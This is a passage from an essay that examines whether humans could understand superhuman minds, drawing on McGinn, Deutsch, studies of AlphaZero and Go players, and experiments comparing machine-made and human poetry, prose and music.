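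People do make choices of this kind without knowing what the result will be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices, such as having a first child, that may change what a person cares about in ways she cannot imagine beforehand. Paul argued that she cannot choose rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel, but that she can choose to have the child because she wants to discover what the new life is like. This may be the best defence of Bostrom's programme, since its central value is the opportunity to explore, and people are already curious. Agar compared Bostrom to someone prepared to buy a house without seeing it. Curiosity is a good reason to try a new sense that can be switched off again, but a much weaker reason to make a change that cannot be undone.

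If a person would need new concerns as well as new senses to appreciate something, Lewis's theory cannot make it good for that person. Bostrom also gave a reason that did not depend on anyone now alive becoming posthuman. We might prefer future people to be posthuman because their lives would be more worthwhile than human ones. That reason would rest on the benefit to them, and would not require us to like posthuman art or thought ourselves.

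## 1989 to 2025: Whether people could understand a superior mind, and what chess and Go show

Bostrom and Agar disagreed about whether posthuman thought would be good for us, but both accepted that present-day people might be unable to understand much of it. Vinge's "opaque wall" across the future suggests something similar. But people can fail to understand a thought for different reasons, some much easier to overcome than others.

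### What "incomprehensible" can mean

An idea is beyond us in principle if no amount of teaching, time or equipment could let a human understand it. It is beyond us in a lifetime if a person could follow any part of it but would die or lose track before putting the parts together. Or it may be beyond us only because nobody has explained it yet, though somebody could.

Baffled people often can't tell which of these has happened to them. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found by brute calculation that a king, rook and knight sometimes need 243 perfect moves to beat a king and two knights. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. He said it was like having the meaning of life revealed, "but it's in Estonian". The comparison fits if the winning moves follow a plan, because a good teacher could then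 translate it. But there may be no plan shorter than the calculation itself, and understanding the win would then mean checking more variations than anyone has time for. Even so, the win wouldn't be incomprehensible in principle, since a child who knows the rules can check any single variation.

### McGinn's case for closed questions

The best-known argument that some truths are beyond us in principle is in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), by the British philosopher Colin McGinn. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it an understanding of that theory. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, and armadillos can't do arithmetic. A theory closed to us could still be true, and it might seem ordinary to a mind that could grasp it.

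McGinn also thought that a mind could notice a problem without being able to form any idea of the solution. He imagined a mind of the kind that the philosopher David Hume believed humans have, in which every idea is a copy of something the senses have supplied. It could never think of atoms, so it would see salt dissolve in water and remain puzzled for ever. McGinn believed that we are in the same position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

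1. Some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious.
2. We could discover it only by examining our own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience does not reveal it, because introspection shows us a pain but not how the pain depends on the brain.
4. Observing the brain does not reveal it either, because the senses show us things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space would make it clear why there is any experience.
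5. We cannot infer it from what we observe in the brain, because we only ever need further physical properties to explain physical observations.
6. So the property is closed to us.

The fifth step is open to doubt because a scientist can include experience in her data from the start, along with observations of the brain. She can compare a brain scan with the patient's report of pain and look for a theory of why the two go together. McGinn could reply that nobody has any idea what such a theory would look like. That may be true, but he himself accepted that a long history of failure is not conclusive.

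For the fourth step, McGinn asked readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicted that they would fail. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that people can sometimes state and test a theory they never find satisfying. Quantum mechanics, for example, predicts experiments very well, yet many physicists still find it bizarre. We might likewise one day write down and confirm the true theory of consciousness and still feel that it explained nothing.

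If McGinn is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than us and still be unable to solve the mind-body problem. He distinguished problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that are closed only to some kinds of mind, and he left open which kind this one is. But he was clear that a large increase in general intelligence would not be enough. However big our descendants' brains became, they would be as stuck as we are for as long as they drew their concepts of the brain and of consciousness from perception and introspection. A mind that formed those concepts by pure reasoning, as we form mathematical ones, might find the problem easy. A machine that solved it would therefore owe its success to being a different kind of mind. The usual series from insect to chimpanzee to human to posthuman omits this difference because it ranks minds by power alone.

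McGinn's argument also applies unequally to art, philosophy and mathematics. He did not think that our mathematical concepts depend on perception or introspection, so he gave no reason to expect mathematical questions that are closed to us. In philosophy, he later added the self and free will to his list of closed problems. His remarks on bats are the most relevant to art. McGinn wrote that a man born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red, and that humans cannot conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. If a composer with a bat's sonar wrote for that sense, we could describe the score's structure but never know how the music felt. This is the most convincing example of art beyond us in principle. But the composer would not need to be clever, since any bat already has experiences that are closed to us.

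### Deutsch's reply

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reprints the central passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In it, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If our brains lack something that no machine could supply, he argued, then part of the world has no explanation, and believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

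Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, added an argument from computer science:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other.
3. The human brain has such a set.
4. So a human brain can think anything that an artificial mind can, given enough speed and memory.
5. Technology can equalise both.

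The second step is a standard result. A cheap phone can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time. Deutsch used the argument against the fear that machines will be to us as we are to insects. He doubted that minds form a hierarchy. He guessed that our ancestors gained the ability to explain things in a single jump, and that an artificial mind would have to make the same jump. On this view, chimpanzees have not made it, so their failure to learn quantum theory is not evidence of a similar gap between two minds that have made it.

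The dilemma does not work against McGinn, because he said that consciousness does have a perfectly natural explanation, which other minds might grasp. He supported this with specific claims about how we form concepts. Those claims may be false, but they are not arbitrary in the way that a myth is. Deutsch's argument is stronger if he means it as a warning against giving up too soon, by assuming that what nobody has yet worked out is beyond us in principle. The French philosopher Auguste Comte made this mistake in 1835, when he declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, physicists were reading it from starlight.

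The argument from computation has a different weakness. A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. One participant in the online discussion remarked that, given endless paper and time, he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still have nothing to say about the result. A fairly modest present-day language model, with 50 billion adjustable numbers, needs about 100 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word. Someone doing one a second by hand, without sleep, would finish the first word after about 3,200 years. She would have carried out the model's computation, but she would know no more about why it produced that word than the man in Searle's Chinese room knows about Chinese.

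Deutsch's defenders answered that he does not equate the two, since he described people as universal *explainers*, which means more than being universal computers. That is a fair reading, but it leaves his conclusion with less support, because Turing proved that a single machine can carry out any computation, whereas nobody has proved that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything. We could not easily check this either because, as another participant observed, no human will ever think of the things that no human can think of.

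### Whether speed and memory are enough to shut people out

Even if Deutsch is right, he has conceded a good deal. "Quantitative limitations amount to qualitative limitations in this case," one critic wrote in the same discussion, because limited memory also limits which theories a person can consider. Deutsch's answer, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that a shortage of hardware is "easily fixable by adding more hardware", though it matters where people add it.

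If the extra hardware stays outside the head, the person may end up supervising a computer that does most of the thinking. Einstein's pencil helped him because the important results came back to his own brain, where he could reason with them. A pencil that needed 3,200 years to produce a word would not have helped. If the hardware goes inside the head, the person may well come to understand, but she is then an enhanced person, and all of Agar's worries apply again. She also might not be able to explain what she had learned to her former self. A participant in the discussion pointed out that he could have taught his kindergarten self to push logical symbols around, but the child would have had no idea why.

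Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible in principle, ordinary people might never have time to follow a superior mind's results. Philosophers can't settle from first principles how far such a mind could shorten its explanations. But programs have been able to beat every human at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016, so there is some evidence about whether the best humans can learn from a superior player.

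### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that the program used and humans did not, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

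They began inside the program. As AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the lists along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the lists along lines that it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*

Here *z⁺* is a list from the preferred line and *z⁻* is the matching list from a rejected one. Many sets of weights might satisfy this, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total size. That leaves most of the weights at zero and makes it more likely that the rest pick out one idea rather than a mixture of several. They treated each resulting set of weights as a candidate concept.

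They discarded more than 98 per cent of the candidates in two stages. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and checked whether it did better on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tested whether each remaining concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and dropped 27.1 per cent of those left.

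Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no description of the ideas behind them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
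| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

With four players and no control group, this is weak evidence. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give it a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted the average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles. Luck would still be an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but the case against it would be much weaker. The players may also have learned only that the strange-looking move was often right. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and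 call their result a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles shows what the players had been missing. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push slightly exposed Black's king, so a few moves later White could safely give up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. A club player can follow this in a couple of minutes once someone points it out, although a world champion did not see it.

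That is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's superiority consisted of things that nobody had yet explained to us. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because Schut and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that a weaker player could pick up, and so were bound to miss any that could not be taught. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or noise, but nobody knows how many were deep ideas that could not be taught quickly. The individual moves made sense afterwards, but the researchers admitted that they could not say exactly what the examples of a concept had in common. The grandmasters had learned to apply something that neither they nor their teachers could put into words. Human apprentices often learn this way too, though it falls short of what a mathematician would call understanding.

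Other researchers have compared the inner workings of chess programs with human thinking. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be found in AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game. AlphaZero and human players had apparently arrived at some of the same ideas because those ideas are useful in chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. They described the deeper layers as "alien". That may be the right word, but a test for concepts we already have can only show that something else is there, not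 whether we could learn it.

### What happened to human Go

The evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's own best move. Each move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the best move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs.

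The quality of human play in Go hardly changed for 66 years. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, other strong programs became available over the next year or so, and human play improved sharply.

Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. After 2016 that move began to come earlier, although it should come later as the records grow, because players have used up more of the short sequences.

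New moves also improved, and by more than familiar ones. Before superhuman programs, a new move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar one, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, so by 2021 new moves were only 0.09 points worse.

The obvious suspicion is that the players were memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

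- They set aside the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched the program's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would be no use. These replies were better as well.
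- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before 2016, so that players who had copied them would no longer count as original. The rise in originality hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, although a player might have memorised a general habit, such as invading the corner early, and applied it in new positions. Because this is a historical record and not an experiment, something else could have contributed to the change. Still, performance had barely changed for decades, and the timing of the change is hard to explain without the programs.

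Even so, the best programs still beat the best professionals easily. But within a few years people came to understand part of what a superior player knew, largely by studying its games and using it to analyze their own. That is more than Vinge's comparison with the lower animals would suggest, since no animal has become better at a game by studying how humans play it.

### Why games are a favourable case

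A Go player who tries a new idea finds out within hours whether it wins, and a program can evaluate it at once. The rules stay the same, and everyone agrees that the aim is to win. A pupil can therefore correct a misunderstanding before it becomes a habit, and she has good reason to trust her teacher, who keeps winning.

Suppose researchers repeated the AlphaZero experiment with moral philosophers, who would judge some hard cases, read a machine's verdicts, and then judge new cases. If the philosophers agreed with the machine more often at the end, they might have learned some ethics or might equally have learned to imitate the machine, and their scores would be the same either way. In chess, agreement with AlphaZero is a reasonable measure of improvement because AlphaZero's moves win games. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of justice, so more effective teaching would be harder to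 distinguish from indoctrination.

Deutsch also argues that chess programs became stronger by increasingly confining their search to moves that lead to a fixed goal, whereas people looking for knowledge invent and revise their goals as they go. A person can abandon a won game to try something more interesting, or invent a different game. Artists sometimes change what audiences want. A study of how quickly people learn to pursue a fixed goal is therefore weak evidence about whether they could follow a machine that had changed the goal.

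Art provides some feedback, because a composer can watch an audience. But audiences disagree, and their taste shifts with what they are used to, so a premiere may fail because the music is bad or because it is unfamiliar. Mathematics is closer to chess, since its rules are strict and a program can check a proof. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 test human understanding more directly than any board game does.

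### What became of the players

AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game, on a part of the board where professionals would not have played, surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind said the program had estimated the odds of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move of his own. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying that the match had made him question human creativity and whether the moves he knew were right. His conclusion at the time was encouraging: "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

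Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". That may not have been his only reason for leaving, because he had been in a dispute with the Korean professional players' association since 2016. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had learned Go as a kind of art, and he thought people had lost much of their awe at originality since the machines arrived. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had long feared something similar for music.

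Other champions reacted differently. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 and stayed at the top of the human rankings until he retired in 2005. Ke Jie of China, whom AlphaGo beat 3–0 in 2017, went on to win more international titles. Lee's despair was therefore not an inevitable result of losing to a machine. Being the best may have mattered more to him than to most players, who have always known that somebody could beat them.

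Chess has become far more popular since machines overtook people. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These totals overstate the number of active players, since many people sign up and never return, and some have more than one account. The growth also owed a great deal to the pandemic, to streaming and to the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Strong programs may not have caused it, but they evidently did not put people off. Spectators also mostly prefer to watch people, even though the computer championships offer better chess. This evidence is less reassuring for mathematicians, because other people need their results and a machine could take over the job of supplying them, whereas nobody depended on chess players in that way.

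The figures for Go are less encouraging. A 2016 survey by the International Go Federation estimated that 46 million people knew how to play and that more than 20 million of them played. In Japan, however, the number of players fell from about 11 million in the early 1980s to around two million in 2016, according to leisure surveys. It has fallen further since, but most of the decline came before any program could beat a professional on equal terms.

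## 1979 to 2026: Art, music and literature made by machines

Chess and Go programs showed they were better than human players by beating them. A composing program cannot beat Chopin that way, so people have to judge its music by listening, and they may also care who or what composed it.

### Hofstadter and the mazurka

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that composing programs would produce no new kinds of beauty for a long time. He thought that a program able to write like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it. He called the idea that a cheap mass-produced box might soon turn out such pieces "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit", a passage he later quoted in *Sounds Like Bach*.

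In the spring of 1995 he found a mazurka in a book by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Chopin wrote dozens of mazurkas, a type of Polish dance, but this one was written in his style by Cope's program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, Cope started the program while putting off a piece with a deadline. He hoped it would write bars he disliked and provoke him to compose better ones.

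EMI cuts up a composer's scores and reassembles the fragments under two main constraints. Each voice has to move from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to appear at a similar point in the new piece as it did in the old one. Hofstadter compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces have to fit together by shape and also make sense in the picture.

He played the mazurka through several times and found it slightly nostalgic and not at all empty. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he wrote that he could easily have believed it was by a graduate student who loved Chopin. He then took EMI on a lecture tour. When he played short pieces by Bach and by EMI, about a third of the audience usually mistook each for the other. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought Chopin had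 written EMI's mazurka and the computer had written Chopin's.

These demonstrations were not experiments. Hofstadter chose the pieces, and one pair of mazurkas cannot show how often EMI would succeed. But the Eastman vote does refute the idea that trained musicians can always hear whether a composer felt anything.

Hofstadter had long believed that people are machines of a kind, but it upset him that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce music, which he had always taken as "direct soul-to-soul messages". In his gloomier moods he thought this would mean that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had believed.

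That inference is too quick, because EMI worked from Chopin's own scores. If someone made a touching letter by rearranging pieces of a poet's letters, nobody would conclude that the poet was shallow. Cope drew the harsher conclusion. Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* reports that he saw nothing very special about Mozart and thought the great composers were clever manipulators of notes. But his program needed Mozart's scores to imitate his style.

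Language models frightened Hofstadter more than EMI had. In the 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that AI might soon be far more intelligent than people and "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". He still felt this way two years later. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) reports that Hofstadter wrote an essay around 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?" Hofstadter later changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

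Hofstadter's two fears are nearly opposites. EMI's mazurka shook him because he understood it at once and found it moving, but in 2023 he feared minds that he would be unable to understand. His experience of playing the mazurka doesn't support the second fear, which rests on the same kind of animal comparison that Finney and Vinge had used.

### Poems without names

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known blind comparison of human and machine poetry, using ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes their two experiments. In one, 1,634 people each read five poems by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style, then guessed which were which. They were correct about 46 per cent of the time.

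That is worse than tossing a coin, and with more than 16,000 guesses it is very unlikely to be bad luck. The journalist Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that the readers could tell the two kinds apart to some extent but got the labels the wrong way round. They seem to have expected a machine to write nonsense, so they assumed that one had written the poems they could not follow. The poem they most often attributed to a machine was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". One reader complained that it made no sense and could not have come from anyone with feelings.

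In the other experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told a third of them that a machine had written the poems, told another third that a person had, and told the rest nothing. Readers who believed a person had written the poems gave higher ratings, whoever the real author was. Those who were told nothing preferred ChatGPT's poems on average. Porter and Machery suggested that people liked these poems because they were easier to understand.

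In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) agreed with that explanation but thought the machine's poems were dreadful. He found that a crude rule could tell them from the human poems about 88 per cent of the time. The rule attributes a poem to the machine if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas with the plainest rhymes. Two-thirds of the readers were not at all familiar with the poet they were reading, and nine in ten read poetry a few times a year at most. Davis accepted that such readers might reasonably prefer something cheerful and shallow, but he did not think their preference made it the better poem.

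He also recalled an earlier test, which the critic I. A. Richards described in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. Many praised a sentimental ballad by an army chaplain, while a sonnet by John Donne disgusted one reader. If untrained readers' blind preferences measured greatness, the chaplain could be called a greater poet than Donne.

### Prose, with expert judges

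Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, partly answered this objection by also asking experts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions, including 20 sample passages and a detailed outline of what should happen. They then fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the group.

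The 28 writers (who never judged their own work) and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. They made 10,920 judgments, choosing the better-written passage or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which make the preferences sound larger than they are. Experts favoured the fine-tuned model's style with an odds ratio of 8.16, which means they chose it 74 per cent of the time. The table converts all the ratios to percentages.

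| Judges and question | Chose the machine after prompting alone | Chose the machine after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

When the machines were only prompted, experts judging quality rejected their prose nearly three times in four, while general readers mildly preferred it. An AI-text detector recognised 97 per cent of these passages, partly because they were full of clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés, after which the detector recognised only 3 per cent of passages and the experts also preferred the machines' prose.

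The experts' 58 per cent for quality is the least certain of these figures, since the data are consistent with anything from about 52 to 63 per cent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.67 when judging the quality of the fine-tuned passages and general readers scored 0.12. The experts therefore largely agreed about which passages were better, and slightly more than half of those were the machine's. General readers agreed so little that their overall preference for the machine is a poor guide to what any particular reader will like.

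However, the machine was competing with talented students who were imitating Han Kang, not with Han Kang herself, and somebody else had planned the scenes. It also had her complete works to learn from, while the students had twenty passages and a description of her style. Imitating a page well is an achievement, but it leaves out most of the work of writing a novel, including deciding what the novel should be about.

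*The New York Times* tested less imitative machine writing in a March 2026 quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson. The machine wrote its own version of each human-written passage, in what the newspaper called its own voice. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54 per cent preferred the machine's writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

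The large number of readers makes the average very precise, but only for the five pairs of passages in the quiz. Five other pairs might have given a different answer. Another weakness, which Leddy (2026) pointed out in *AI or Humans?*, is that an AI model picked the human passages as well as writing the passages they were compared with. Leddy thought some of its choices were not especially good.

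### What a label can do

To study the effect of a work's origin, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its origin. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes listening tests in which researchers may tell listeners who or what composed a piece, withhold that information, or lie about it.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants. People thought less of the same text when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped a person write it, largely because it seemed less authentic. The drop was consistent but small. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, puts the average at 6.2 per cent, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated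 by artificial intelligence*, Raj said that the experiments don't measure how good machine writing is, because the text never changed.

People may also rate a story lower without acting on that judgment. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people part of a short story, labelled as written by a human or by AI, and let them give up money or time to read the ending. People who saw the AI label had a lower opinion of the story, but would give up about as much to finish it as those who saw the human label.

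Honest labels showing whether a person or a machine wrote a book may not protect authors' income. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that generating 100,000 words in an author's style typically costs $81 in computing, compared with $25,000 for one of their human writers. The $81 excludes the editing needed to make a publishable book, but even so, readers who slightly prefer human work may not be willing to pay the difference.

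### Chiang's argument from choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, argued that machines are the wrong kind of thing to make art, whatever readers prefer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Art results from making a great many choices, and the small ones matter as much as the large ones.
2. The author of a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred.
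3. The program has to fill in the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which is bland, or mimic one writer, which is derivative.
4. Neither method produces interesting art.

Chiang allowed for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly rewriting his instructions and having the program revise its pictures, to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. Chiang thought someone who worked this way could deserve to be called an artist. He was less hopeful about writing. In an interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said it was hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, because their medium is sentences and he could not see how a machine would give them more control over those.

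Miller's case shows that counting choices is a poor test. Picking one image out of 5,000 takes about twelve yes-or-no decisions, far fewer than a painter makes in a morning, and a haiku requires fewer choices than a long office memo. Even with all the rewriting, the most important question is whether Miller was selective about the right things.

The third step has not held up well either. It fits the prompted passages that Chakrabarty's experts disliked, which were bland and full of clichés. The fine-tuned passages were derivative, as Chiang predicted, but the researchers had asked for imitations, and the experts liked them slightly better than the human ones. Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that machines were writing bad poetry at the time, but thought the reason was still unknown and objected to treating the technology itself as the barrier. Matteo Wong (2024),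 in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, argued that AI art is real, though not revolutionary.

Even if Chiang's arithmetic is right, it shows only that the person who typed the prompt deserves little credit for the work, which could still be good. A Renaissance patron who ordered an altarpiece with a hundred-word contract might deserve little credit for it, yet the altarpiece could be a masterpiece because the painter made all the other choices. The dispute is then whether a machine can take the painter's place. Chiang argues that it can't, because it has nothing it wants to say.

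### Art as communication

Chiang thinks that using language requires an intention to communicate. A chatbot can print the words "I am happy to see you", but it has no feelings or desires, so he thinks it has not communicated anything. An apology is valuable when the speaker is sincere, even if many other people have used the same words. He believes that a novel or painting is also an act of communication, and that it matters because a particular person draws on their own life to make it.

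Hofstadter had come to disagree with part of this. He told Kim that symbols have meaning when a system uses them in a way that reliably tracks the world, and that today's systems increasingly do so. If he is right, a machine's description of a chilly night means something. But an apology also requires somebody to be sorry. A love poem may likewise require feelings, and nobody knows whether a machine could have them.

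A better reply is that much art is not a message. Hofstadter told Horgan that "beauty is its own goal" and that Chopin's mazurkas do not lead us to truth. People can enjoy a carpet's pattern without wondering what the weaver wanted to tell them. Chiang's account fits elegies and autobiographical novels better than carpets or fugues, so it is a stronger defense of some arts than of others.

People also communicate with words they did not write. A mourner who reads a psalm at a funeral is saying something to the people around her, and she could do the same with a machine's poem. People would then still communicate through art, although the poet who might have written something for the occasion would lose the work.

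### Why origin might matter

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared *The Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The painting lost most of its standing, although it looked the same as before.

Philosophers who defend this reaction argue that a painting is also something a person did. Vermeer worked out how to paint light falling across a room, and van Meegeren copied his solution. If we admire a painting partly for that work, then people who admired van Meegeren's forgeries were admiring something he had not done. A machine's sonnet might please us as much as one by Keats and still not be the same kind of achievement, because it was not written by a young man with tuberculosis.

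But a listener who wants beautiful music has no obvious reason to ask how hard it was to write. Knowing where a work came from can also prevent people from judging it at all. In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) recalled that one record company refused EMI's music as too classical in style to be contemporary, and that others then told him it was too recent to be classical. Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet in Porter and Machery's study, was not bothered by readers who preferred the machine's poems. "I don't care who wrote it," she said, according to Smithsonian magazine.

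People in the label experiments marked down identical words because of their stated origin. This proves prejudice only if the words are all that a reader could reasonably value. A widower who discovers that his wife copied her love letters from a book will think less of them, and he is not wrong about the prose. The words may well be all that matters in a thriller read on a train, but it becomes more reasonable to care who wrote a work the more it resembles a letter.

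### Two ways to surpass human art

Machines might make better works for human audiences than people do, or they might make works that only machines can appreciate. Forecasts of art greater than Mozart's often conflate the two, but the experiments are evidence only about the first.

These results support a fairly modest version of the claim. A machine imitating another writer's style for a page or so can match or slightly outdo trained young writers, in the opinion of other trained young writers. That is more than Hofstadter expected in 1979, and the models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. But readers choosing between two passages after one reading favour whatever pleases quickly. To show that a machine had surpassed George Eliot, one would want it to write a long novel that experienced readers kept returning to for decades.

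These experiments also haven't tested Hofstadter's prediction about new kinds of beauty, because nearly all of them had machines imitate existing work. A machine that invented a style might do badly in such a test. Parisian critics mocked the Impressionists in 1874, and the academic painters would probably have won a blind vote that year.

Works that only machines could appreciate would pose little threat to human artists, because people would still want music they could follow. Hofstadter's comparison with cockroaches concerns such works, whereas EMI raised the prospect of machines writing music that people love.

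Human listeners could judge music made for machines no better than they could judge a fugue in ninety voices, but they could check whether several machines agreed on which works were best. Agreement would be weak evidence if engineers had trained all the machines on the same material, because they might have learned the same preferences from it. It would be stronger evidence if the machines had developed separately, though they could still be agreeing about something other than beauty. The evidence would be most persuasive if people learned from a machine to hear a little of what it detected in the music, as chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, but any music they came to enjoy this way would no longer be for machines alone.

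## 2003 to 2026: Whether philosophy can be left to machines

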